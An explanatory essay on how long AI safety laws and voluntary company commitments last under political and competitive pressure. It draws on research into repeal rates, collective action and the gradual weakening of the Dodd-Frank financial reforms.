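# How durable AI safety rules and company commitments are under deregulatory pressure

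## What it means for a safety rule to last

AI safety rules oblige the people who build or use artificial intelligence to limit the harm it can do. Some are laws, and others are promises that companies have published about their own conduct, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Governments and companies wrote many of these rules in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a good number have since disappeared or become weaker. In the United States, Liu (2026) recounts in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight. In June 2026 it issued Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit frontier models (the most capable ones) for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and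 a later president could cancel the order with a signature.

Researchers studying pensions, bank regulation and climate policy have long asked why some rules outlast the politics that produced them. Their vocabulary applies to AI safety rules with few changes.

### Who can undo an obligation

Obligations differ first of all in who has the power to end them and how much trouble that takes.

| Instrument | What it is | Who can undo it, and how |
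| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A law that a legislature has passed | The legislature, by passing another law; a court, if the statute breaches the constitution |
| Agency rule | A binding regulation that an agency issues under a power the legislature gave it | The agency, through a formal procedure; the legislature; a court |
| Executive order | A president's directive, mostly to the government's own departments | The same president or any later one, by signature; Congress, where the order rests on a statute |
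| Guidance | An agency's statement of how it reads the law or means to use its powers | The agency, usually without any public procedure |
| Code of practice | A detailed text that companies may sign, often to show that they comply with a law | Each signatory, by withdrawing; the body in charge of the code, by revising it |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by one company or several | The company that made it |
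| Frontier safety framework | A company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models | The company, by publishing a new version |

Of the government's instruments, agency rules have the most elaborate repeal process. American law treats repealing a final rule as a form of rulemaking, so the agency must publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, publish the result and in most cases wait at least 30 days before the repeal takes effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). The report also describes a faster route. Under the Congressional Review Act, both houses of Congress can strike down a recent rule through a fast-track resolution, which needs the president's signature. The agency may not then issue another rule that is "substantially the same". Congress can use this route only for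 a limited time after a rule becomes final, but a lookback provision extends it to rules from the last several months of an outgoing administration. A rule that an agency finishes in a president's final autumn is therefore much easier to overturn than the same rule finished two years earlier.

An executive order has no such protection. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. The next three presidents each reversed their predecessor on this requirement within weeks of taking office: Bill Clinton in February 1993, George W. Bush in February 2001, and Barack Obama in January 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024).

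Codes of practice fall somewhere between laws and company promises. The European Union published one for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool, and companies that sign it get a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite them to sign again when the text changes. A company that withdraws must still obey the Act, but it loses the simpler way to show that it complies.

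A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes unless a law prevents it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models). METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, though the number of versions doesn't show whether the revisions tightened or loosened the policy.

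### Durability, and what it is not

An obligation is durable to the extent that it keeps its force and its level of protection over time when someone with power wants it gone. A rule that nobody opposes may last fifty years without anyone learning whether it is durable, and some rules survive because they are too weak to provoke opposition. According to GOVTRAN's *Durable climate policies for turbulent times*, policy researchers usually expect a durable policy to last at least one electoral cycle and ideally two. Most AI safety rules have not yet existed for one cycle.

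A rule's durability is separate from its strictness, which is how much it demands at a given time. A duty to file a one-page notice can last for decades, while a total ban can end within a year. Effectiveness is separate from both. If a city without thunderstorms required a lightning rod on every roof for a century, the rule would be durable and strict but would protect no one.

Rigidity is resistance to any change, including improvement, and it can make a rule less durable. For example, a benefit fixed in dollars loses value to inflation every year, so it is less durable than one adjusted each year to keep up with prices. Liu sees the same problem in AI legislation, which can become outdated before it clears committee.

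### Six forms of erosion

Erosion is any loss of an obligation's force. It takes six main forms:

- Repeal removes the obligation altogether. The union notices went this way in 1993, came back in 2001 and went again in 2009.
- Postponement moves the application date, the day from which people must obey. Suppose a legislature requires sprinklers in hotels from 2027 and then changes the year to 2030. Guests go three more years without them, and the rest of the text reads as before.
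- Dilution leaves the obligation on the books and lowers what it demands, as when a yearly bridge inspection becomes an inspection every three years.
- Non-enforcement leaves the duty intact while nobody makes anyone perform it. Think of a speed limit on a road that the police have stopped patrolling.
- Override happens when a higher authority displaces the rule of a lower one. A town bans smoking in restaurants, and the state then forbids towns to regulate smoking. Where US federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption.
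- Drift is loss of effect because the world changes while the text does not. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year.

Drift is the least visible of these. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) distinguish it from two other quiet kinds of change. In conversion, officials reinterpret an existing rule to serve a new purpose. In layering, lawmakers add a new policy on top of an old one, which changes how the old one works. Both require someone to act, whereas drift happens when nobody does. This suits opponents of a popular rule, because blocking an update is usually far easier than passing a repeal and harder for voters to trace. Galvin and Hacker also count it as drift when an agency's inspectors do not keep pace with the population or the activities it regulates. This overlaps with non-enforcement, and the practical difference is whether someone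 decided to stop enforcing the rule or the workload outgrew the staff.

Some obligations also expire on a set date, without anyone repealing or breaking them. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge to curb AI's risks to elections. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the accord expired at the end of that year and that nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it.

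### Four questions for any case

People who argue about whether a rule has survived are often answering different questions. Four of them cover most of the ground:

1. Is the text still in force?
2. Has the level of protection it requires fallen?
3. Does anyone enforce it?
4. Has conduct changed?

Anyone with access to the statute book can answer the first question. The second has to be answered in real terms to catch drift. A minimum wage of seven dollars still requires seven dollars after twenty years of inflation, but that money buys less. The fourth question is usually the hardest because it requires evidence of what happens inside companies.

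Whether a safety rule has lasted can depend on whether one looks at its text or its enforcement. Congress sometimes attaches a provision to a spending bill that forbids an agency to use its funds to enforce a particular rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, such a provision does not repeal a final rule that has taken effect, and the agency keeps its power to issue rules. The rule still requires the same level of protection, but the agency may not spend money on making anyone comply. The effect on conduct is uncertain. A factory that has already bought the safety equipment may well keep using it. A factory that has not bought it has little reason to start, but it runs the risk that enforcement will resume, because a spending restriction normally lapses with the fiscal year unless Congress renews it.

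Organisations may also follow a standard before the law requires it. In 2014 the US standards agency NIST issued a cybersecurity framework as voluntary guidance. Federal auditors then organised their reviews of other agencies around it, and in 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo required those agencies to use it. Contractors followed, and several states gave companies that met such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole, but by Liu's account it became the private sector's default approach. The legal form of an obligation therefore determines how hard it is to undo, but not how many people would comply without it.

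### Political and competitive pressure

Deregulatory pressure is the push on governments or companies to loosen obligations. It has two sources. Political pressure comes from those who hold public power, such as a president who has promised to cut rules or a foreign government that threatens tariffs. Competitive pressure comes from rivals who stand to gain if a company or country slows down.

Kraus attributes the retreat from AI safety among liberal democracies to both, and gives the Trump administration a large share of the blame. But France changed its position about a year before Trump's 2024 election. It had proposed extending the EU AI Act to general-purpose models, and some 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the French AI company Mistral rose to prominence. One of Mistral's co-founders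 warned that the cost of compliance could kill the company. Competition seems to be the better explanation for France's reversal.

A company can easily face both pressures at once, because each adds to the other. For example, a developer may have promised to hold back any model until it passes certain tests. If political pressure leads the government to drop a law that held a rival to the same tests, the rival can skip them and sell sooner, which puts competitive pressure on the developer to break its promise. Competition also adds to political pressure, since companies that fear falling behind lobby for looser laws. A law that binds every firm in a market takes away the advantage of skipping the tests, but the next legislature can repeal it. A company's own promise can survive without a legislature's support, though it doesn't bind competitors.

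### Why small groups outlast large ones

When a safety rule protects millions of people and annoys a few firms, the firms often win. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who attacked the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a later article, *collective action* (2008), he used the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. If the farmers are rational and self-interested, they all keep their money and the lobby never forms, even though every one of them wants the tariff.

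This problem gets worse as the group grows. If a group of *n* identical members would gain *G* in total, each member's share is *G/n*. A member will pay the cost *c* of acting alone only if *G/n* is greater than *c*. Each member gets half of the gain in an industry of two firms, a tenth in an industry of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million.

Suppose a safety rule costs ten firms $10 million a year each and spares ten million people $30 of harm a year each. Its benefits total $300 million a year, three times its costs. But if a $5 million lobbying campaign would decide whether the rule is repealed, only the firms have a reason to campaign. Any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out ahead in the first year, while each citizen has only $30 a year at stake.

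Small groups have a further advantage because each firm notices what the others do and can bargain with them over who pays. A member much larger than the rest may carry most of the cost alone, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Large groups, which he called latent, can also organise, but they need selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals, insurance and referrals. Consumers and taxpayers mostly have no such incentives.

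This argument explains which groups get organised. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) extends it to explain which groups stay organised, by considering what happens in a crisis. A crash or scandal gives ambitious politicians a reason to take on the work of organising the public, and reform passes. When the alarm fades, the public becomes a latent group again, while the industry remains organised throughout.

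Olson limited his own claim. Single industries are small groups, but business as a whole is a large, latent one. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, for example, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He expected an industry to get its way on narrow matters such as a tax loophole or a tariff, but to do much less well on questions that divide the whole country, where it faces unions and other large organisations. He also thought the theory was of little use for studying philanthropic bodies.

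That last exception may be important for AI, because many of the groups that campaign for safety rules are nonprofits. Research on the US financial reforms that followed the 2008 crisis also suggests that such groups can matter. *After Dodd-Frank* found that the fate of the reforms depended on expertise and on new organisations, including small advocacy groups, that existing theories of business power had left out. Kastner (2016), in *The Power of Weak Interests in Financial Reforms*, concluded that weak groups can beat richer opponents if they form broad coalitions with one another and with influential allies inside and outside Congress. Neither finding refutes Olson's argument, because someone still has to pay for the advocates every year without expecting to get the money back.

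## How often laws are repealed, and what predicts it

If small groups of firms stay organised while the public loses interest, we would expect governments to repeal safety laws often. Political scientists have tested a broader version of this prediction by counting how many American agencies, spending programs and laws end, and at what age. AI laws are too recent to study this way, so these counts are the closest substitute for a base rate.

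### The repeal hazard

The repeal hazard is the chance that a legislature will repeal a law during a given period, usually a year, if the law was still in force when the period began. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws in one year and repeals 40 within the next decade. The hazard in the eleventh year is the share of the remaining 60 that it repeals that year.

Researchers estimate hazards with survival analysis, a family of statistical methods that Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, explain by comparison with medicine. Epidemiologists use it to study how long patients live with an illness and whether a treatment changes that. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, and nobody knows when they will die. Leaving them out would make the illness look deadlier than it is, so survival analysis includes them and records that they lived at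 least that long. Laws pose the same problem because many laws in any sample are still in force when the study ends.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hazard of repeal is 6% a year for a law's first ten years and 1% a year after that. About 54% of laws would survive the first ten years (0.94^10), and about 90% of those would survive the next ten, leaving 49 of every 100 after two decades. If the hazard had stayed at 6%, only 29 would be left.

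Most of these studies also examine what raises or lowers the hazard. They usually report relative changes. For example, if an event raises a 6% hazard by two-thirds, the new hazard is 10%.

### Agencies are less durable than they look

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman published a book on whether government organisations are immortal. Of the 421 agencies he examined, only 27 no longer existed, which suggested that they nearly are. But Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman had drawn his sample from agencies in existence in 1923 and 1973. The sample therefore missed any agency created and closed between those years, which made agencies look more durable than they were. It also covered only agencies inside the executive departments.

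Lewis collected the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in its official manual, excluding advisory bodies and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%, although the article prints 62%) had ended by the close of 1997. Dividing the endings by the agencies' combined years of existence gives an average rate at which agencies ended of about 3.8% a year. About 15% of the agencies that Kaufman found in 1923 disappeared over fifty years, or only 0.3% a year.

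Lewis's figure overstates how often the government stopped doing an agency's work. He counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and old set of functions, even when its staff and much of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. The four narcotics agencies that the government replaced with the Drug Enforcement Administration also count as terminated, even though the change was a victory for people who wanted stricter enforcement.

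In a second article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis found that agencies last longer when Congress insulates them from the president, and that regulatory agencies also last longer.

| Feature of the agency | Estimated chance of surviving fifty years with it | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt from the White House's normal budget review | Close to 60% | 20% |
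| Has regulatory functions | 48% | 25% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 35% | 25% |

Agencies created by statute rather than by executive action were another 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to last fifty years. A commission with several members was only about a third as likely to last that long as an agency with a single head, unless its members had fixed terms and the law required party balance. These figures are projections from a statistical model. The data cover 52 years, so Lewis could have observed very few agencies for fifty.

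He explained the pattern by arguing that insulated agencies stay closer to what the typical member of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. He assumed this closeness and did not measure it.

### Programs, laws and referendums

An agency can outlive the rules it was set up to enforce, so studies of programs and laws are more relevant. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 1% chance of being terminated and a 4% to 5% chance of being either altered or terminated, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. At those rates, about 90% of programs would survive a decade, but only 60% to 66% would survive unaltered.

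Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals of US federal laws between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. No government publication lists repeals, so they searched historical newspapers and reference works. Their list favours repeals that people noticed at the time. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

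The most optimistic numbers come from state referendums. *How long do policy changes matter* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, studies more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. He compared the narrow winners with the narrow losers, reasoning that luck decides such close votes and the two groups are otherwise alike. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in place. Just under 40% of those that had barely failed were also in place, because many of them passed at a later attempt. The 40-point gap is the lasting effect of winning the original vote. He found no difference in how long policies with large and small fiscal effects lasted, which is evidence against the idea that only trivial policies survive.

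### The first ten years

A law's age is one of the better predictors of its repeal. Ragusa writes in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeal is most likely in the first ten years after a law passes and much less likely after that. Berry and his colleagues found that federal programs also became less likely to be ended after about a decade.

For agencies, though, the risk rises before it falls. Lewis's estimates imply that an office created by executive action, with no special protection, faces a yearly risk that peaks at nearly 9% around its second year and falls to about 6% by its tenth. For a regulatory agency created by statute, the risk peaks at only about 2%, around the eighth year. The type of curve Lewis fitted always rises and then falls, but he chose it because it matched the data better than the alternatives. An early rise makes sense if the people who passed a law usually hold power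 for its first year or two, and its opponents have to win an election before they can change or repeal it.

Even a small yearly risk of repeal can add up to many repeals of older laws, because a law that lasts spends far more years beyond its first decade than in it. Most repeals may therefore not happen within the first ten years. The landmark repeals of the 1990s that Ragusa lists all ended older laws. The national speed limit had stood for about twenty years, and the Glass-Steagall banking law and Aid to Families with Dependent Children had each stood for more than sixty.

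Researchers disagree about why laws become less likely to be repealed as they age. Berry and Howell argue that a program needs time to build up outside interest groups and an internal bureaucracy that will protect it. Freitas-Groff looked for evidence that policies create their own support and found none. He thinks interest in an issue is unusually high when it reaches the ballot, then returns to normal, so few people try to reopen the question.

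The decline could also occur without any law becoming safer, because fragile laws tend to be repealed first. Suppose 50 fragile laws each have a 10% annual risk of repeal and 50 sturdy ones have a 1% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%, then falls to 3.5% among the laws that survive ten years and about 2.2% among those that survive twenty, although no individual law's risk has changed. Lewis tested for such hidden differences among agencies and found no evidence of them. If they exist among laws, a law that lasts ten years was probably sturdy from the start, and helping a fragile law survive a few more years would do little for its long-term prospects.

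### Who holds power

Agencies and laws are most at risk when their opponents win elections. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the other's. Terminations of federal programs rose in Ronald Reagan's first year and again after Republicans took Congress in the mid-1990s.

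Unified control only weakly predicts repeals of major laws. Ragusa and Birkhead found that two other conditions matter much more. One is the majority party's cohesion, which they measured by how often its members vote against one another. The other is whether the majority is newly ascendant, meaning that it has just taken Congress after a long time in the minority. Such a party has a backlog of laws it wants gone and has usually campaigned against them. The two conditions reinforce each other. In their model, a one-standard-deviation increase in cohesion would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal when Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades as the "permanent minority". More cohesion made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

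This helps explain why Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in 2017. They held the presidency and both chambers, and *Congress in Reverse* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2020) counts more than fifty symbolic votes against the law in the preceding six years. But the party was divided over the issue, and its congressional majorities were not new, since it had won the House in 2010 and the Senate in 2014.

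The politics at the time of enactment may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how soon Congress amended significant laws and found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. In a later project, they found that Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government. These findings suggest that compromise laws get reopened more often, which counts against the common advice to seek broad support so that a law will last. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, and Lewis found that divided government at an agency's creation had no clear effect on how long the agency lasted.

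In their 2020 book, Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that legislatures mostly repeal laws that work badly. Ragusa describes politicians' talk of repealing bad laws as "cheap talk" that hides partisan motives. If he is right, fixing a safety law's technical defects won't do much to prevent its repeal, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

### Why repeal is harder than enactment

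Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber of Congress than any other type of bill, even after controlling for other features of the bills. They classified every bill introduced over sixty years as a new law, a reauthorisation, an amendment, an appropriation or a repeal.

One reason repeal is difficult, according to Ragusa, is that a pure repeal leaves legislators much less to bargain with than a new law does. They can adjust a new bill until enough members support it, and they can trade votes across its provisions. A pure repeal offers only two outcomes, the present law or the situation before it.

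Existing laws also have beneficiaries, and voters tend to resist losing a benefit more strongly than they would have campaigned to get it. When a law's benefits go to a small group, the advantage Olson described makes repeal harder, because the group would lose a lot and everyone else would gain too little to notice.

Finally, a party that has built its reputation on a law will defend it whether or not it works well, partly to deny its rivals a victory. In the American system, a repeal bill must pass through several stages, and defenders need to block it at only one.

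Even very prominent repeal campaigns usually fail. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures passed by Congress. The drive against Prohibition succeeded in 1933, fourteen years after ratification. The drive against the Affordable Care Act failed. So did the campaign against a clause of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states restrict union membership requirements, although Democrats called for full or partial repeal of the act in nine party platforms.

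### How far this carries over to AI laws

Every AI law passed since 2024 will remain inside the ten-year window until at least 2034. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so its window includes the European elections of 2029 and 2034. California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, became law in September 2025, and its window ends in 2035. A federal AI law passed in 2027 would have three presidential elections in its window.

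If AI laws fared like the federal programs that Berry and his colleagues studied, about one in ten would be ended outright over the same length of time, and more than a third would be either changed or ended. This is a rough starting point, and there are reasons to think AI laws are more vulnerable than those programs were.

A spending program creates beneficiaries who know what they would lose if it were repealed. Subsidies such as those in the Inflation Reduction Act go to named companies in particular districts. But people saved from an accident by a safety rule usually don't know it. The small, organised group that Olson describes is then the firms that want the rule gone, so repeal meets less of the resistance that Ragusa describes. The long lives of regulatory agencies in Lewis's data offer some reassurance, but an agency can keep its name and staff for fifty years while its rules grow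 weaker.

It is also uncertain when the ten-year period starts. If laws become safer because people acquire a stake in them, a law gains little protection before its application date. Companies have not yet hired compliance staff or bought testing services, so few people would lose anything from repeal. Maltzman and Shipan add that rational firms won't invest in complying with a law they expect to be rescinded or revised. Postponing the application date could therefore weaken a law by delaying that investment and by making firms doubt they will ever need it.

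If Freitas-Groff is right that fading attention protects laws, the application date matters less, but AI laws would probably lack that protection. He found that policies persisted less when they directly affected more people, had more news coverage before the vote, or were likely to attract more interest afterwards. More than a billion people now use AI, and public attention to it is unlikely to fade over the next decade.

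These studies also miss much of what can happen to an AI law. Ragusa notes that Congress can in effect undo a law by amending it, withholding its funding or failing to reauthorise it, and that a president can do a great deal through administrative action. After the 2017 drive to repeal the Affordable Care Act failed, Congress reduced the Act's penalty for going without health insurance to $0. In a count of repeals, the Act survived, although one of its central requirements no longer had any force. An AI law would also count as surviving if a legislature postponed its obligations or its regulator stopped bringing cases.

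The research on repeal also omits override by a higher level of government. Research on partisan turnover would predict a low risk of repeal for California's SB 53, because Democrats have had a majority in the state legislature for decades. But Congress could preempt the law without any vote by that legislature.

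## How reforms after financial crises are weakened

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, to make large banks less likely to fail and to protect people who borrow from them. The Act is still law, so it would not appear in a count of repeals. But regulators never adopted one of its most important rules, Congress repealed or narrowed several others, and the consumer agency it created has almost stopped bringing new cases. Legal scholars have followed these changes closely, so the Act is a good case for studying how a safety law can weaken without being repealed.

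### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the pattern the "regulatory sine curve", because regulation tightens after a crisis and then loosens. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces it back to the South Sea Bubble, the collapse of a British company's shares in 1720. The cycle runs like this:

1. A crash does visible damage, and people who normally ignore financial regulation become angry.
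2. Politicians harness that anger, and the legislature quickly passes a large reform.
3. The crisis ends and public attention moves elsewhere. Government rescues may speed this up. Wilmarth (2013), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, attributes the public's loss of interest after 2008 largely to the public money that saved the banks.
4. Lobbyists turn to the agencies that are writing the detailed rules. Many of them are former regulators, and no group with comparable money argues the other side.
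5. The agencies write weaker rules, or none, and enforce them less.
6. The legislature repeals or amends the reform in small pieces, most of them too technical to make anyone angry again.

The explanation for this cycle is based on Olson's argument about small groups. In his 2012 article, Coffee added that rules protecting against a system-wide collapse have even fewer defenders than other financial rules. Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors, but they may side with the banks on this issue because tighter rules can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

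Coffee's theory predicts that reforms adopted after a crisis will weaken, but not when. After the South Sea Bubble, Parliament banned forming joint-stock companies without a royal charter, and the ban lasted about a century. The American securities laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched for fifty years, and Dodd-Frank for only a few. The lack of a timeline makes the theory hard to refute, because a reform that is still strong may not have started to decline yet.

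Deposit insurance is probably the best example of a reform that was not weakened. Congress created it in 1933 over the objections of large banks. It covered $2,500 per depositor at first and now covers $250,000, a large increase even after inflation. Depositors know they have it, and small banks rely on it to compete with large ones. The South Sea ban also had support from the South Sea Company itself, because it kept out competitors. A reform seems more likely to avoid being weakened if an organised group or a great many voters would notice losing it.

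### Why Glass-Steagall lasted longer

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred commercial banks from underwriting securities, which means buying newly issued shares or bonds from a company to resell them. Congress repealed this ban in 1999, but the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and a supervisor of large banks, had already loosened many of the Act's restrictions during the 1980s. The Act's full protection therefore lasted closer to fifty years than sixty-six.

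Coffee gives several reasons why Dodd-Frank fared worse than the reforms that followed the 1929 crash. That crash produced vivid villains, and the reforms targeted their conduct. The public may also have understood and liked a law that kept banks small. After 2008, voters knew they hated bailouts, but few had a view on the right leverage ratio for a large bank. Dodd-Frank also threatened bankers' pay, which gave them a strong personal reason to resist it. And banks could argue that deregulation would mean more and easier loans, which appeal to borrowers of every political persuasion. Coffee thinks banks lacked this argument after 1929.

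These explanations are plausible, but they are based on very few laws. Two other explanations seem at least as important. Glass-Steagall protected investment banks from competition by commercial banks, so part of the financial industry had a reason to defend it. Congress also wrote Glass-Steagall's central prohibitions into the statute, whereas it left much of Dodd-Frank's content to regulators. The law professors Dan Awrey and Kathryn Judge count 243 rulemakings that Dodd-Frank required from eleven agencies (*Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, CLS Blue Sky Blog).

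Each rulemaking gave the industry another chance to weaken the reform. By June 2013 regulators had missed 175 of the 279 Dodd-Frank Act deadlines that had passed, according to Wilmarth. He describes how the industry lobbied agencies to delay or soften rules, sued to overturn finished ones, and backed bills to repeal parts of the Act or freeze agency budgets. In 2011 the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, persuaded a federal court to strike down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate their own candidates for company boards. The court agreed that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly analysed the rule's costs and benefits.

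### Dodd-Frank, rule by rule

Before 2008, bankers who sold mortgage securities collected bonuses when a deal closed, often long before the loans went bad. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in the crisis and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict incentive pay that could cause a bank serious losses. Their drafts would have delayed up to 60% of senior executives' incentive pay for up to four years, so that a bank could cancel it if the deals failed. The banks fought over which other employees the rule would cover. A single trader can bankrupt a bank, but traders whose bonuses were delayed could leave for hedge funds, so the banks wanted their own boards to decide which employees counted as risky. Regulators agreed to this in their 2011 draft.

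They adopted neither that draft nor a revised one from 2016, and the first Trump administration shelved the project. Coffee considers this the reforms' most important defeat, and most of it happened under Barack Obama, who had signed the Act. Six agencies had to issue the rule jointly, so any one of them could hold it up. Four of them proposed it again in 2024 without the Fed, but no final rule followed.

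Congress also repealed most of the swaps push-out before it had much effect. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a borrower's default. The push-out, part of Dodd-Frank, required banks to move their riskier swaps business into separate companies that could not draw on deposit insurance or emergency loans from the Fed. Regulators gave banks until July 2015 to comply, but Congress passed the repeal in December 2014. It was part of a large spending bill, so legislators who objected had to risk a government shutdown. The *New York Times* had reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House bill with the same aim.

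Another rule required firms that bundle mortgages into securities to keep at least 5% of the risk. Safe mortgages were exempt, so the exemption's breadth depended on how regulators defined "safe". They considered requiring a down payment but dropped the idea, and the resulting exemption was so broad that Barney Frank, one of the Act's two main sponsors, called it "the loophole that ate the standard". The economist Charles Calomiris, writing for the Cato Institute in 2018, points out that the lobbying coalition included urban activist groups as well as housing firms and mortgage brokers. He thinks Olson's model fits banking poorly because bank borrowers, unlike aluminium buyers, organise and lobby.

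Regulators and Congress have weakened the Volcker rule, which bars banks from trading securities for their own profit, since it took effect in July 2015. Such trading is hard to distinguish from buying securities to serve customers or hedge a risk. The original rule presumed that a bank holding a position for less than 60 days was trading for its own profit. Regulators dropped that presumption in 2019 and loosened the limits on investing in private funds in 2020. Congress had already exempted most banks with assets under $10 billion. Even so, Coffee doubted that banks' speculative trading would return to its earlier level, because many traders had moved to hedge funds. Some had left partly because they expected limits on bonuses, but those limits were never imposed.

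Dodd-Frank imposed its strictest supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised this threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, and released about two dozen banks from that supervision. It let the Fed decide whether to apply the stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. A far more ambitious bill, the CHOICE Act, had passed the House but lacked the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Coffee saw the 2018 law as the start of a "death by one thousand cuts", while Calomiris took its modest scope as evidence that deep changes could not pass.

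Stress tests estimate whether a bank would have enough capital left after a severe recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The 2018 law ended the tests that banks with less than $250 billion in assets ran on themselves, and let the Fed test those with $100 billion to $250 billion less often. The Fed still tests the largest banks, but in September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to change the process (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will seek public comment on its scenarios and models each year and average a bank's results over two years. Averaging slows changes in both directions. If a bad result would have raised a bank's required capital buffer from 3% to 5%, the requirement rises to 4% first. The Federal Reserve (2025) said the comment process would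 make the tests more transparent and accountable, and it probably will. It may also make them easier to pass, because banks that know the models can choose assets on which the models predict smaller losses.

Central clearing has held up best. Before 2008, two banks that traded a swap relied on each other to pay. Dodd-Frank required them to put standard swaps through a clearing house, a company that stands between the two sides and pays if either defaults. Some banks avoided American rules by trading through foreign subsidiaries, but the requirement remains and most standard swaps now go through clearing houses. According to Awrey and Judge, clearing has made the market more transparent but created a new danger by concentrating so much risk in a few places. Clearing houses earn fees on every trade, so they would lose money if Congress repealed the requirement.

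### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees mortgages, credit cards, student loans and similar products. Most agencies need Congress to approve their budget every year, but the Bureau draws money from the Fed, up to a limit, so that its opponents in Congress could not cut off its funding by refusing to pass a budget.

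This protection has survived in part. The Supreme Court upheld the funding arrangement in 2024. In 2025 Congress cut the funding limit by almost half, and the administration argued that the Fed could pay the Bureau only out of profits, which the Fed did not have at the time. In September 2026 an Oregon judge rejected this argument and ruled that the Bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funds (Law360, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*). *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that at least three federal judges have now ruled against the administration's attempt.

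But secure funding does little good if the Bureau's director doesn't want to spend it. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on firing the director, so a president can now install a sympathetic one at any time. President Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, the Bureau's acting head. Vought supports abolishing the Bureau and told Congress he had found it "weaponized", according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026). Acting heads can serve only for a limited time. The administration extended Vought's term by 210 days by nominating a little-known official as permanent director, and a Bureau spokesperson reportedly admitted that this was the purpose, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau* (2026).

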